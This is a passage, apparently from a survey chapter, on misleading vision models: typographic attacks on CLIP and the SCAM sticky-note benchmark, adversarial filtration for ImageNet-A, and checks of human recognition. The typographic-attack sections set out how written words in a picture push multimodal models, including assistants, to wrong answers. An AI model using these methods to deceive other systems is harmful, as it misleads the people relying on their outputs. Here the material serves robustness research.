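Captions that repeat writing in the picture are common. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) searched almost two billion pictures from LAION-2B, a public collection used to train many of these models, and found writing in 54.6% of the pictures. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% when the researchers allowed for small reading errors by their software.

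They then erased the writing and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average similarity between picture and caption, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP, fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing randomly placed regions of similar shapes lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from removing the text.

The LAION-2B team used the same CLIP model to select its data, keeping only image-text pairs with a similarity score above 0.28. Lin and colleagues conclude that this selection favoured pictures with text in them. CLIP's tendency to respond to written words in images therefore helped shape the data used to train later models.

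Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder describes another of their examples, in which the word "pizza" caused CLIP to classify a dog as a pizza.

They named this a typographic attack. It seems to work through CLIP's internal features. One responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", so a few dollar signs can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI, where the team worked, points out that the attack needs only pen and paper, unlike a printed adversarial patch.

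### Handwritten notes in SCAM

To measure how widespread the problem is, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it. Nine people took the pictures indoors and outdoors with different smartphones. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words.

The researchers also made two edited versions of every scene. In one, they covered the writing with the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they replaced the writing with the same word in a computer font, matching the colour of the original ink.

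The models had to choose between two labels, the object's name and the written word. For CLIP and related models, the answer was the label with the higher similarity to the picture. The larger question-answering models received both labels as options (a) and (b).

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336, trained by OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
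| CLIP ViT-B-32, trained on LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The 99 CLIP-type models lost 26 percentage points on average with handwritten words and 36 with typed ones. The twelve question-answering models lost about 27 points on average with handwritten words, with losses ranging from 3 for GPT-4o to 59 for a small LLaVA model. OpenAI's CLIP, at 33.9%, gave the word on the note about twice as often as it named the object.

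The average for CLIP models includes some weak models that the notes hardly affected. Several small models scored about 75% on all three versions, probably because they could not read the notes. A model can therefore look robust on such a test because it cannot read.

Training data made a large difference. One CLIP design recognised 88.7% of the objects beside handwritten notes after training on an unfiltered web collection, but only 71.2% when the trainers had first filtered that collection with OpenAI's CLIP. Both versions recognised more than 98% when the notes were blank. This fits the argument of Lin and colleagues that filtering with CLIP passes on its tendency to rely on text in images.

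A model's language component also affects how easily written notes mislead it. LLaVA uses the OpenAI vision encoder from the first row of the table, yet the version with the largest language model scored 84.9%. When Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a more resistant encoder, it did no better on SCAM than the original. Larger notes misled the models more often, and a photographer can easily vary a note's size.

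None of these models is newer than 2025. The scores show that the problem had become much smaller in the best models by then, but they don't show how current models would perform.

### One scene in three versions

One scene shows a clock next to a note with the word "taxi". In the researchers' illustration, a CLIP-type model gives "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. The clock might be hard to recognise from that angle, so this result alone does not prove that the word caused the error. Comparing the result with those for the other two versions of the scene shows whether the word was the cause.

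| Comparison | What differs | What a different answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten "taxi" against blank note | The handwriting | The writing caused the error |
| Typed "taxi" against blank note | The typed word | Typed text can cause the error too |
| Handwritten against typed "taxi" | The style of the letters | The lettering affects the result |

The first comparison, between photographs of the same clock with a blank note and with a handwritten one, tests most directly whether the writing misleads the model. If the model outputs "clock" for the blank note and "taxi" for the handwritten one, the writing must be responsible, because the clock, room, light and note are the same. If it outputs "taxi" for both, something else in the picture is misleading it. A photograph of a different clock without a note would provide a much weaker comparison.

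Any writing might have disturbed the model, but this is unlikely, since there is no reason a scribble would lead it to answer "taxi" in particular. A fourth version with a meaningless word would test this directly.

The blank note in SCAM is a digital edit. Someone who wants only unedited photographs can put the camera on a tripod and take one picture with a blank note and another with a written one.

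The typed version is useful for trying out an idea before staging it. In scenes where a typed word failed to mislead the better CLIP-type models, a handwritten word succeeded only about 3% of the time. For question-answering models, the figure was 14%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a reliable substitute for handwritten ones, but this holds better for the CLIP-type models than for the question-answering models.

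### When a written label is good evidence

The writing on an object often identifies it. People rely on the label to tell a jar of salt from a jar of sugar, and a model that didn't use it would do worse. *Pixels still beat text* tested CLIP on small pictures of animals and vehicles with handwritten class names pasted onto them. When the names were correct, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

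Whether writing is a spurious cue therefore depends on where it is. A name printed on a packet is part of the object and matches the contents well beyond the training photographs, whereas a sticky note beside a clock is not part of the clock. The model mistakenly treats both as equally good evidence. In terms of the cow and camel example, the word has a high ratio that is justified for packaging but not for loose notes.

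A model can also read well without being misled by text. Westerhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA models with larger language components did better both on SCAM and on reading tests. Such a model can use a written word without taking it for the name of the object. A remedy that stops a model from reading would remove this ability.

### How the question changes the answer

The two-way choice in SCAM may exaggerate how often a model would misdescribe a scene in its own words. A model that must choose between "clock" and "taxi" cannot answer that the picture shows a clock beside a note that says "taxi". Soon after the apple example appeared, other users of CLIP reported that more descriptive labels greatly reduced such errors. A label such as "an apple with a piece of paper that says iPod" correctly describes both the object and the written word.

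A general warning is less effective. Westerhoff and colleagues added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, and the models remained about as easy to mislead as before.

The wording of the misleading text also matters. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested newer models on 499 pictures that conflict with common sense, with a false sentence supplied alongside the picture rather than inside it. GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions correctly from the picture alone, and 7.9% when it also received a false sentence written by a Gemini model. With false sentences written by GPT-4o, it scored 68% on a sample of 100 of these pictures.

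Lai and Huang raised the 7.9% to 84.2% by splitting the task into two steps. GPT-5.1 first described the picture without seeing the sentence, then answered using both the description and the sentence. This helped most of the six models they tested, but one did better when it received the picture and the sentence together. When the text is on a sticky note in the picture, a tester can separate the two only by covering the note.

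## Selecting misclassified photographs from large collections

Nobody has to stage a misleading photograph if someone else has already taken one. Neuhaus and colleagues searched existing photographs for cues they already knew, such as bird feeders. Adversarial filtration needs no suspected cue. It starts with a large collection of labelled photographs and keeps only those that a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used it to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unedited photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. (They also built ImageNet-O, which shows things outside the 1,000 classes.)

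### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted every error to be a gross one, such as confusing a Persian cat with a candle, rather than a forgivable one, such as confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They also left out rare animals, products that had changed a lot since 2012 (such as iPods), things that often form the background (such as valleys), and classes that tend to appear together (such as "bee" and "honeycomb").

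The photographs came from the nature site iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and people's tags served as provisional labels. ImageNet's own test pictures would not have been enough, because removing the correctly classified ones would have left some classes with none.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained one further on the 200 classes and ignored the other's scores for the remaining 800. Each classifier received ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded the photograph if either classifier labelled any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. The 15% limit removed near misses, but neither rule required the classifier to be confident in its wrong answer.

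Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others. To get a wider variety, Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 photographs of each mistake. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then spent several months selecting clear photographs that each showed only one class.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues give the number of dragonfly photographs left after each step.

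| Step | Photographs left | Share of the previous step | Share of all downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | – | 100% |
| Filter with two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Limit of 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 5.5% | 0.1% |

None of these percentages is an error rate. The 11.0% is lower than an ordinary test would give on the same photographs, because the filter gave the classifiers 20 chances at each one instead of a single chance. But the figure is probably inflated by photographs among the 8,925 that have a wrong tag or show no recognisable dragonfly. Nobody has measured how far these two effects cancel out.

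The limit produced the 16.3% figure, but the figure still shows how varied the errors were. With at most 15 photographs per wrong label, the 1,452 photographs must include at least 97 of the 199 possible wrong labels.

The 5.5% mainly reflects how much time the students had, since Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more. If that means at least 200 more, then at least 280 of the 1,452 photographs, or 19%, were usable. Applying the same share to the 8,925 photographs suggests that about 2% of the downloads were clear pictures that both classifiers badly misclassified. This is a rough guess for one insect on one website, and the limit of 15 changed the mix of errors it is based on.

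The final 0.1% therefore understates the share of photographs that someone building a similar set could expect to use. A smaller download would have been enough to find 80 dragonflies. But dragonflies are popular with iNaturalist's users, and the same method may find far fewer usable pictures of a household object.

### Transfer to models outside the filter

Ordinary classifiers are usually right at least 90% of the time on ImageNet's own photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-A to test many models that they had not used in the filter.

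| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Guessing among 200 labels would give 0.5%. The photographs therefore misled DenseNet-121 almost as reliably as the networks in the filter, though larger and newer designs did better. (Scores have risen much further since then.)

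In the pose search by Alcorn and colleagues, high transfer rates meant little because AlexNet also misclassified nearly every random pose. Such broad failure is less likely to explain the transfer here. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs because a ResNet-50 recognised them or came close, so a comparable network such as DenseNet-121 would probably have recognised most of the downloads. Hendrycks and colleagues could have checked this by testing DenseNet-121 on a random sample of the downloads, but they report no such test.

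"Natural Adversarial Examples" also tested whether training on photographs from the new sources would help. A ResNet-50 retrained on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 photographs per class, stayed below 2% accuracy on the rest. On ObjectNet, by contrast, retraining with only eight photographs per class had raised accuracy by 10 points. An unfamiliar style of photography is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the errors on ImageNet-A.

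### Recurring mistakes

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed several patterns, many involving an object's surroundings. Classifiers tended to label wood "nail", snow "shovel", leafy branches "capuchin" (a monkey), dumpsters "garbage truck" and hummingbird feeders "hummingbird".

Other mistakes seem to come from applying a label too broadly. The networks applied "tricycle" to bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators. They could also mistake thin lines spreading from a point for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders.

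These patterns are useful suggestions for a photographer, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how often each one occurred. Some errors followed no obvious pattern. The label for a swimming alligator changed erratically between unrelated classes across different frames, and classifiers labelled other pictures of the animal "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

### Backgrounds and framing

Filtration removes photographs that a classifier can solve with a simple spurious cue, such as the grass behind a cow, as Hendrycks and colleagues hoped. But it also removes photographs of cows that the classifier recognises by their shape. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes a related filter and the risk that removing examples with spurious cues also removes genuinely easy ones. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore does not by itself show that a model relies on spurious cues.

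Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, blame large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds for the errors. They noticed, for example, that ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some of those in ImageNet-A lie on the shore. They made heatmaps for 100 randomly chosen photographs. In about 70% of the misclassified ones, the area that contributed most to the wrong label did not overlap with the object.

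To test their explanation, Li and colleagues had an object detector find the object before a classifier labelled it. The detector was trained on about 88,500 ImageNet pictures with a box around the object. In their strongest system, the detector proposed 20 regions of each photograph, the classifier EfficientNet-B7 labelled each region, and the system chose the most confident label. Accuracy rose from 44.70% for the classifier alone to 53.95%, which they report as the best result at the time for a model trained only on ImageNet. A smaller network, ResNeXt-101, improved from 7.43% to 22.31% when it became part of a detector.

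Finding the object helps, but the detector also enlarges it, so Li and colleagues asked ten volunteers to draw boxes around the objects by hand. The researchers dropped 127 photographs that showed several classes or that the volunteers could not recognise even when they knew the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. On the remaining 7,373 photographs, removing the background while keeping the object at about its original size raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 16.94%. Enlarging the object as well raised it to 25.17%.

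These gains for ResNet-50 probably overstate the effect of the background. The filter selected photographs that the network got wrong, so almost any change could only improve its score. The results for networks not used in the filter are better evidence. With cropping and enlargement together, ResNeXt-101 rose from 5.85% to 34.80%, and the best EfficientNet-B7 from 44.73% to 59.63%.

Large backgrounds also can't explain all the errors. In 2,140 photographs, the object's longer side took up more than half of the frame. Removing the background from these photographs raised ResNet-50's accuracy to only 11.92%, a smaller gain than average.

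Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found that much simpler cropping helps too. They enlarged every photograph in ImageNet-A and kept only the middle, without knowing where the object was. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from almost zero to 14.58%, and that of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer not used in the filter, rose from 9.64% to 24.69%. Cropping this way works because most of the objects are near the centre. CLIP became less accurate when the pictures were enlarged, so framing is a bigger problem for some models than for others.

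A photographer may be able to mislead an older classifier just by standing farther back. Photographing the same object from two distances, with the same surroundings in view, would show whether its size in the image matters.

### Errors that remain after cropping

Li and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, to study errors that do not come from the background. They dropped photographs in which the object was unusually small for its class and photographs that ResNet-50 recognised once cropped. They then cropped the rest so that the object filled about as much of the picture as it usually does in ImageNet.

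This left 3,286 photographs. The best EfficientNet-B7 classified 49.57% of them correctly, compared with 35.48% before trimming. Two trained people recognised more than three-quarters of a sample. Li and colleagues attribute the model's remaining errors to the objects themselves, which may be partly hidden, badly lit or at an odd angle. The 49.57% is hard to interpret, however, because the second round of filtering removed the photographs for which cropping had helped ResNet-50.

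### Texture

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, propose a different cause, texture. They noticed that ImageNet-A photographs given the same wrong label, such as "honeycomb", often had similar textures. To measure this, they first ran 362,880 computer-made pictures of 56 textures through a ResNet-50 and used its labels to build a profile of the classes it associates with each texture. It often labelled waffled textures "waffle iron", for example.

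They then compared the network's output for a real photograph with the 56 profiles and took the most similar one as the photograph's texture. They also found the most common texture for each class in ImageNet's validation photographs. More than 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs had a texture other than the most common one for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture matched the wrong label. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

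The argument is partly circular, because the method infers the texture from the network's output. Suppose a network labels a wire basket "honeycomb" because of the basket's shape. Its output will resemble the profile of whatever texture usually leads to "honeycomb", and the method will report that texture even if the basket doesn't have it. We would also expect a mismatch with the true class for almost any misclassified photograph. If the method picked one of the 56 textures at random, it would miss the right one about 98% of the time.

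To check the textures their method assigned, Hoak and colleagues asked ten graduate students to choose the best of four textures for ordinary ImageNet photographs. The students agreed with the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance, but agreement ranged from 13% for "cobwebbed" to over 90% for "hairy". They did not repeat this check on ImageNet-A, where the network misclassifies the photographs and the method is most likely to fail.

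Another result is evidence against texture as the main cause. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained on pictures with the textures of paintings, which forces it to rely less on texture. It scored only 0.13 percentage points higher on ImageNet-A than an ordinary ResNet-50. This evidence is fairly strong, because a network that relies on different features from the one used to filter the photographs should have had an advantage.

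Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They measured how often each network classified pictures by shape rather than texture when the two conflicted. If reliance on texture caused the errors, the networks that relied more on shape should have done better on ImageNet-A. But only networks with a strong preference for texture improved noticeably. The network with the strongest preference was not the best, however, and a training method can raise both accuracy and reliance on texture. The measure also uses the artificial pictures that Burgert and colleagues criticised. The comparison makes a simple texture explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that relying on texture helps.

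Background and framing are a better-supported explanation than texture, because Li and colleagues changed the photographs and measured the effect. Texture may still cause some errors.

### What one misread photograph can show

A misclassified photograph shows that the classifier can make that mistake, but not why. If the classifier labels a dog in snow "shovel", the snow is only one possible cause, because the dog may also be small, dark or partly hidden.

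Even a large collection of misclassified photographs has to be compared with correctly classified ones. If 60% of the misclassified dogs are in snow, that is evidence that snow matters only if snow is less common among the dogs the classifier recognised. People who build a filtered set have the photographs needed for this comparison but usually discard them. For dragonflies, the filter removed 72,488 photographs from the same website as those it kept. These would make a better comparison group than ImageNet's own pictures, which differ from the kept photographs in many other ways.

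Changing one thing in the misclassified photograph, as in the background swaps, is a better test. Hendrycks and colleagues changed only the colours of a picture that a classifier had confidently labelled "banana". The classifier then gave the correct label, so colour must have contributed to the error. Someone who staged a scene can also change it and photograph it again. The main disadvantage of filtration is that this is rarely possible with a stranger's photograph.

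### How the choice of filter affects scores

A filtered test set is hardest for the model that filtered it and for similar models. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from seven existing test collections, some of which contain drawings or digitally altered pictures. They kept the images that one CLIP model, ViT-L/14, misclassified in all 324 versions they tried, each with a different zoom or position. After they removed bad labels, 10,980 images remained. Comparing scores on this set and on ImageNet-A shows how much the choice of filtering model matters.

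| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A, filtered with ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Hard, filtered with CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 1.75% | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 0.21% | 14.74% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 9.64% | 18.52% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 71.28% | 1.86% |

Neither ImageNet-A nor ImageNet-Hard ranks ResNet-50 and CLIP fairly. CLIP is by far the best of the four models on ImageNet-A and the worst on ImageNet-Hard, where even AlexNet from 2012 beats it. A version of the same CLIP model that takes larger pictures did almost as badly on ImageNet-Hard, with 2.02% accuracy, although it was not used in the filtering.

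*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports the same problem in tests with 18 pretrained models. Filtering lowered scores most for models built on the same base as the filter, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Filtering also tended to select examples whose labels human annotators disagreed on.

Filtering also makes wrong labels more common, for a similar reason. In a made-up example, a collection has 1,000 photographs, 20 of them with wrong labels, and the classifier misreads 10% of the others. The filter keeps the 98 misread photographs and nearly all of the 20 with wrong labels, since a correct answer counts as an error there. The share of photographs with wrong labels therefore rises from 2% to about 17%. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong even after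 their checks. The method therefore requires careful selection by hand.

A score on a filtered set also says little about accuracy in ordinary use. Suppose that a model recognises 2% of the dragonflies that passed the filter and 95% of those that the filter removed. Its accuracy on all the downloads, taking the tags as correct, would be

0.11 × 2% + 0.89 × 95% ≈ 85%

The 95% is invented to show that a model can score 2% on the filtered photographs and still recognise most dragonflies. Anyone who builds such a set should therefore name the filter model and also test on a random sample of the unfiltered photographs. Filtering with several unrelated models avoids putting just one at a disadvantage, but it still favours models unlike any of the filters.

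## Checking that people recognise the object

When a classifier labels a photograph of a hammer "shovel", the photograph reveals a fault in the classifier only if people see a hammer. Someone building a set of misleading photographs therefore has to ask people what the object in each one is and whether the classifier's label could also be right.

### Choosing the raters

The person who staged a photograph already knows what it shows, so someone else who knows the class has to judge whether the object is recognisable. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) cite a check in which experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology found that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird pictures had the wrong label. ImageNet's makers had found only five mistakes in 1,500 pictures of all kinds. Recognising household objects takes less expertise. Scored against Vasudevan and colleagues'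 corrected labels, the best human labeller in an earlier ImageNet study got 99.0% on objects but 95.4% on animals and other organisms.

People in different countries may also disagree about what an object is called or what it normally looks like. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) therefore asked 44 annotators from five countries whether they agreed with the labels, and collected alternative names for the most disputed classes.

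In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed pictures for ten seconds to paid participants, some online and some in a laboratory. The online workers were right about 90% of the time, and the laboratory participants were almost always right. The researchers attributed the difference to distraction, so anyone building a dataset with online workers should expect some wrong answers even for clear pictures.

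### Free naming and lists of options

Asking people to name the object in their own words gives the best evidence that they recognise it. The drawback is that somebody must then decide whether "sofa" counts as "couch". A list of options avoids this, but it lets people guess. If everyone who fails to recognise the object picks evenly among k options, the share who do recognise it is

share recognising = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

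With two options, a score of 90% means that 80% of people recognised the object. With 50 options, the same score means almost 90%.

Listing answer options also gives people hints. Ollikka and colleagues point out that someone who can't make out a stretcher may see it after reading the choices "stretcher" and "matchstick". A two-option test therefore shows only that people can match the picture to its name, not that they would recognise the object unprompted. Asking "Is this a stretcher?" is an even weaker test, because it suggests the answer and offers no alternative.

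### Human scores on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A

*ObjectNet* reports that seven annotators were right about 95% of the time, and calls this figure preliminary. The annotators were asked which objects were present in the scene, so they could name several, whereas a classifier's top-1 answer is a single label. Borji similarly objects that listing the objects in a scene is a different task from recognising one object out of context.

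The photographs that the annotators consistently got wrong showed either unusual examples of a class or viewpoints that hid the object's distinctive features. While drawing boxes around the objects, Borji found other reasons that some were hard to recognise. He could identify one pet food container only by reading its label, a fan looked very different in motion, and a printer was hard to make out in dim light.

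Human accuracy on ImageNet-A is estimated at about 90%, based on the graduate students who built the set. They had memorised the 200 classes and picked the photographs for clarity, so outsiders might do worse. The nearest independent test used ImageNet-A-Plus, a cropped and further filtered version made by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained two annotators on three pictures per class and required each to reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures before the test. The annotators could look at the training pictures during the test, and they scored 79.5% and 76.7%. These scores can't replace the 90% estimate, because the extra filtering changed the mix of pictures, but they show that trained people miss a fair number of photographs of this kind when choosing among 200 classes.

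Such rough figures for human accuracy were good enough in 2019, when ResNet-152 scored 29% on ObjectNet, but they are too imprecise to show whether a model that scores above 90% is as accurate as people.

### People and models on unusual poses

Ollikka and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using rendered 3D models rather than photographs. They chose 51 objects that an EfficientNet classifier labelled correctly when upright, then rendered each in 180 random rotations. From these they took one pose that EfficientNet read correctly and one that it misread. For six objects it misread none, which left 147 images:

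- 51 upright objects
- 51 rotated objects that EfficientNet read correctly
- 45 rotated objects that EfficientNet misread

The viewers were 24 Finnish students. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise that stopped them from processing the image further. They then chose between two labels. Afterwards they saw the same images again without a time limit, and took about two seconds per answer. The five vision networks were limited to the same two labels.

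| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With enough time, people recognised objects in unusual poses as accurately as objects in usual ones. When they saw an image for 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks and recognised only about 40% of the rotated objects, after correction for guessing. The two Gemini models came close to the human score, but their training data may have included the 3D objects, which were available online.

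EfficientNet chose the poses, which biases the comparison. The five networks averaged 54.2% on the poses that EfficientNet had misread and 80.0% on those it had read correctly, while people did about equally well on both. Even the second group, which favours networks if anything, left a gap of almost 20 points. In an earlier test by Abbas and Deny, EfficientNet misread 14.5% of random poses. If that rate held for these objects, the networks' accuracy on random poses would be roughly

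0.145 × 54.2% + 0.855 × 80.0% ≈ 76%

That is still far below the human score, but the gap shrinks from about 32 points to 23. The wrong option in each question also came from EfficientNet's guesses, which may have misled similar networks more than they misled people.

### What the loss under brief viewing suggests

Accuracy fell much more on rotated objects than on upright ones, so people probably need extra processing to recognise an odd pose. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may need time to gather enough visual detail, or that later stages of the visual system may send signals back to earlier ones. The flickering noise would interrupt these signals. They also suggest that people may move their eyes over the object, but that takes longer than 150 milliseconds, so it can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The experiment doesn't show which of these processes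 matters. The vision networks in the test process each picture in a single forward pass, so they gain nothing from a longer look.

Nor does it show that a hurried person sees as a network does. To compare the mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two viewers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the images. If they actually agree on 79%, then κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. The networks' mistakes were significantly more consistent with one another's than with those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. The networks misclassified a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, although most people identified it correctly.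 People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which the networks classified correctly.

Raters checking a label should have as long as they like, because allowing them only a fraction of a second understates what people can recognise. Brief viewing is useful for measuring how hard a picture is.

### Minimum viewing time

Mayo and colleagues turned this idea into a score for individual photographs. They took 2,500 pictures each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, in 50 household classes that people seldom confuse, and cropped them around the object. Online workers saw each picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds, then picked one of the 50 class names. Seven people saw each picture at each duration, and nobody saw the same picture twice. A picture's score is its minimum viewing time, the shortest duration at which most people name the object correctly.

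They then measured the accuracy of models on pictures with different minimum viewing times. The table shows results for two of the models, a CLIP model and a ResNet-50 with further training on the 50 classes.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ResNet-50 on ObjectNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | 94.4% | 80.3% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
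| 100 milliseconds | 85.2% | 62.9% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| 250 milliseconds | 79.6% | 44.8% | 86.0% | 78.2% |
| 10 seconds | 64.7% | 27.0% | 72.3% | 70.1% |

Both models did worse on pictures that people needed longer to recognise, as each column shows. Comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet within a row shows what is hard only for the model. Among pictures that people recognised in 17 milliseconds, ResNet-50 misclassified about 20% of those from ObjectNet but only 6% of those from ImageNet. For the pictures that took people longest, the gap grew to 38 points for ResNet-50 but was only 2 for CLIP. That last row covers times from a quarter of a second to ten seconds, though, so its ObjectNet pictures may also be harder for people than its ImageNet ones.

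Someone building a set of misleading photographs can sort them in the same way:

| How people do | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|
| Most recognise the object in a flash | The picture is hard only for the model, which makes it the clearest example |
| Most recognise it only after a longer look | The error counts, but the picture is also hard for people |
| Most fail even without a time limit | The picture does not belong in the set |

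Mayo and colleagues found that ImageNet and ObjectNet were about equally hard for people, and that both contain few hard pictures. If so, ObjectNet's extra difficulty is specific to models. But they chose ObjectNet pictures in which the object was centred and clear after cropping, and used ImageNet's pictures without further selection. The full ObjectNet collection may therefore be harder for people than their sample.

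Seven people per duration is also a small number for judging one picture. If 40% of all people can recognise an object at a given duration, at least four of seven will do so 29% of the time, and the picture will pass. The scores are more reliable as averages over many pictures. Cropping removes the misleading part of photographs that mislead by their surroundings, so raters should see those photographs whole. According to Mayo and colleagues, testing a few hundred pictures online costs only hundreds of dollars.

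### When the model's answer is also right

An apparent error may come from the label rather than the classifier. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes a study in which people viewed pictures with computed pixel changes that had made a classifier change its answer. They agreed with 22% of the supposedly wrong answers, often because the object named was visible somewhere in the picture.

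Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every error made by a very large vision transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They used 20,000 ImageNet pictures for which earlier reviewers had listed all the acceptable labels they could find. The model made 676 errors judged by those lists. A panel of five decided that in 298 of these cases (the paper also gives 296), or about 44%, the model's answer was correct, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong. The error rate fell from 3.7% to 2.1%.

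New answers from a second model and a sample of the first model's errors on ImageNetV2 gave similar results. Each time, nearly half of the apparent errors were not clear errors. Three kinds of label fault imitate a model error:

- **Two objects in one photograph.** Vasudevan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one valid label. A builder can clear away other objects that have a class of their own, or accept their names too.
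- **Overlapping class names.** ImageNet has both "missile" and "projectile missile", and the panel had to decide when dough becomes a bagel. In ObjectNet, Borji found envelopes that were hard to tell from letters. The same fault shows up in 797 ImageNet test pictures that also occur in the training set, since every one of them has a different label there.
- **Wrong labels.** One picture labelled "bee" shows a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. The model answered "fly" and lost a point for it.

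The panel sorted the 378 errors that remained.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Nearest label for something outside the 1,000 classes | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious cue | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer, labelled "desktop computer" |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove labelled "hamper" |

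About 52 of the original 676 errors (8%) were thus due to spurious cues. In one, the model labelled a hammer "shovel". The hammer was standing upright outdoors, as were the shovels in all ten of the most similar training pictures. Staged photographs should produce a larger share of such errors than ImageNet's ordinary pictures, but the 8% figure shows how much an unreviewed list of errors can overstate the number due to spurious cues.

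The panel called 155 of the 378 errors major, meaning that anyone who understands the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. A photograph meant to mislead only a classifier should cause errors of this kind.

### Photographs on which raters disagree

The panel's five members first judged the new answers separately, then discussed every picture on which they disagreed. Those in the minority argued their case before a final majority vote, and the panel marked ties "unclear". Vasudevan and colleagues report that a single member quite often noticed evidence that the others had missed. In one case, the panel accepted "taxi" for a yellow car after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and searching for pictures of that city's taxis.

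Asking five experts to identify an object with the help of a web search is a good way to correct a label, but a poor way to show that people recognise the object easily. An object that takes this much effort to identify is not easily recognised, whatever its correct label. The panel also saw the model's answer and confidence while judging, which may have made members more willing to accept the answer. Mixing the model's answers with random wrong labels, without telling raters which is which, would reveal raters who agree too readily.

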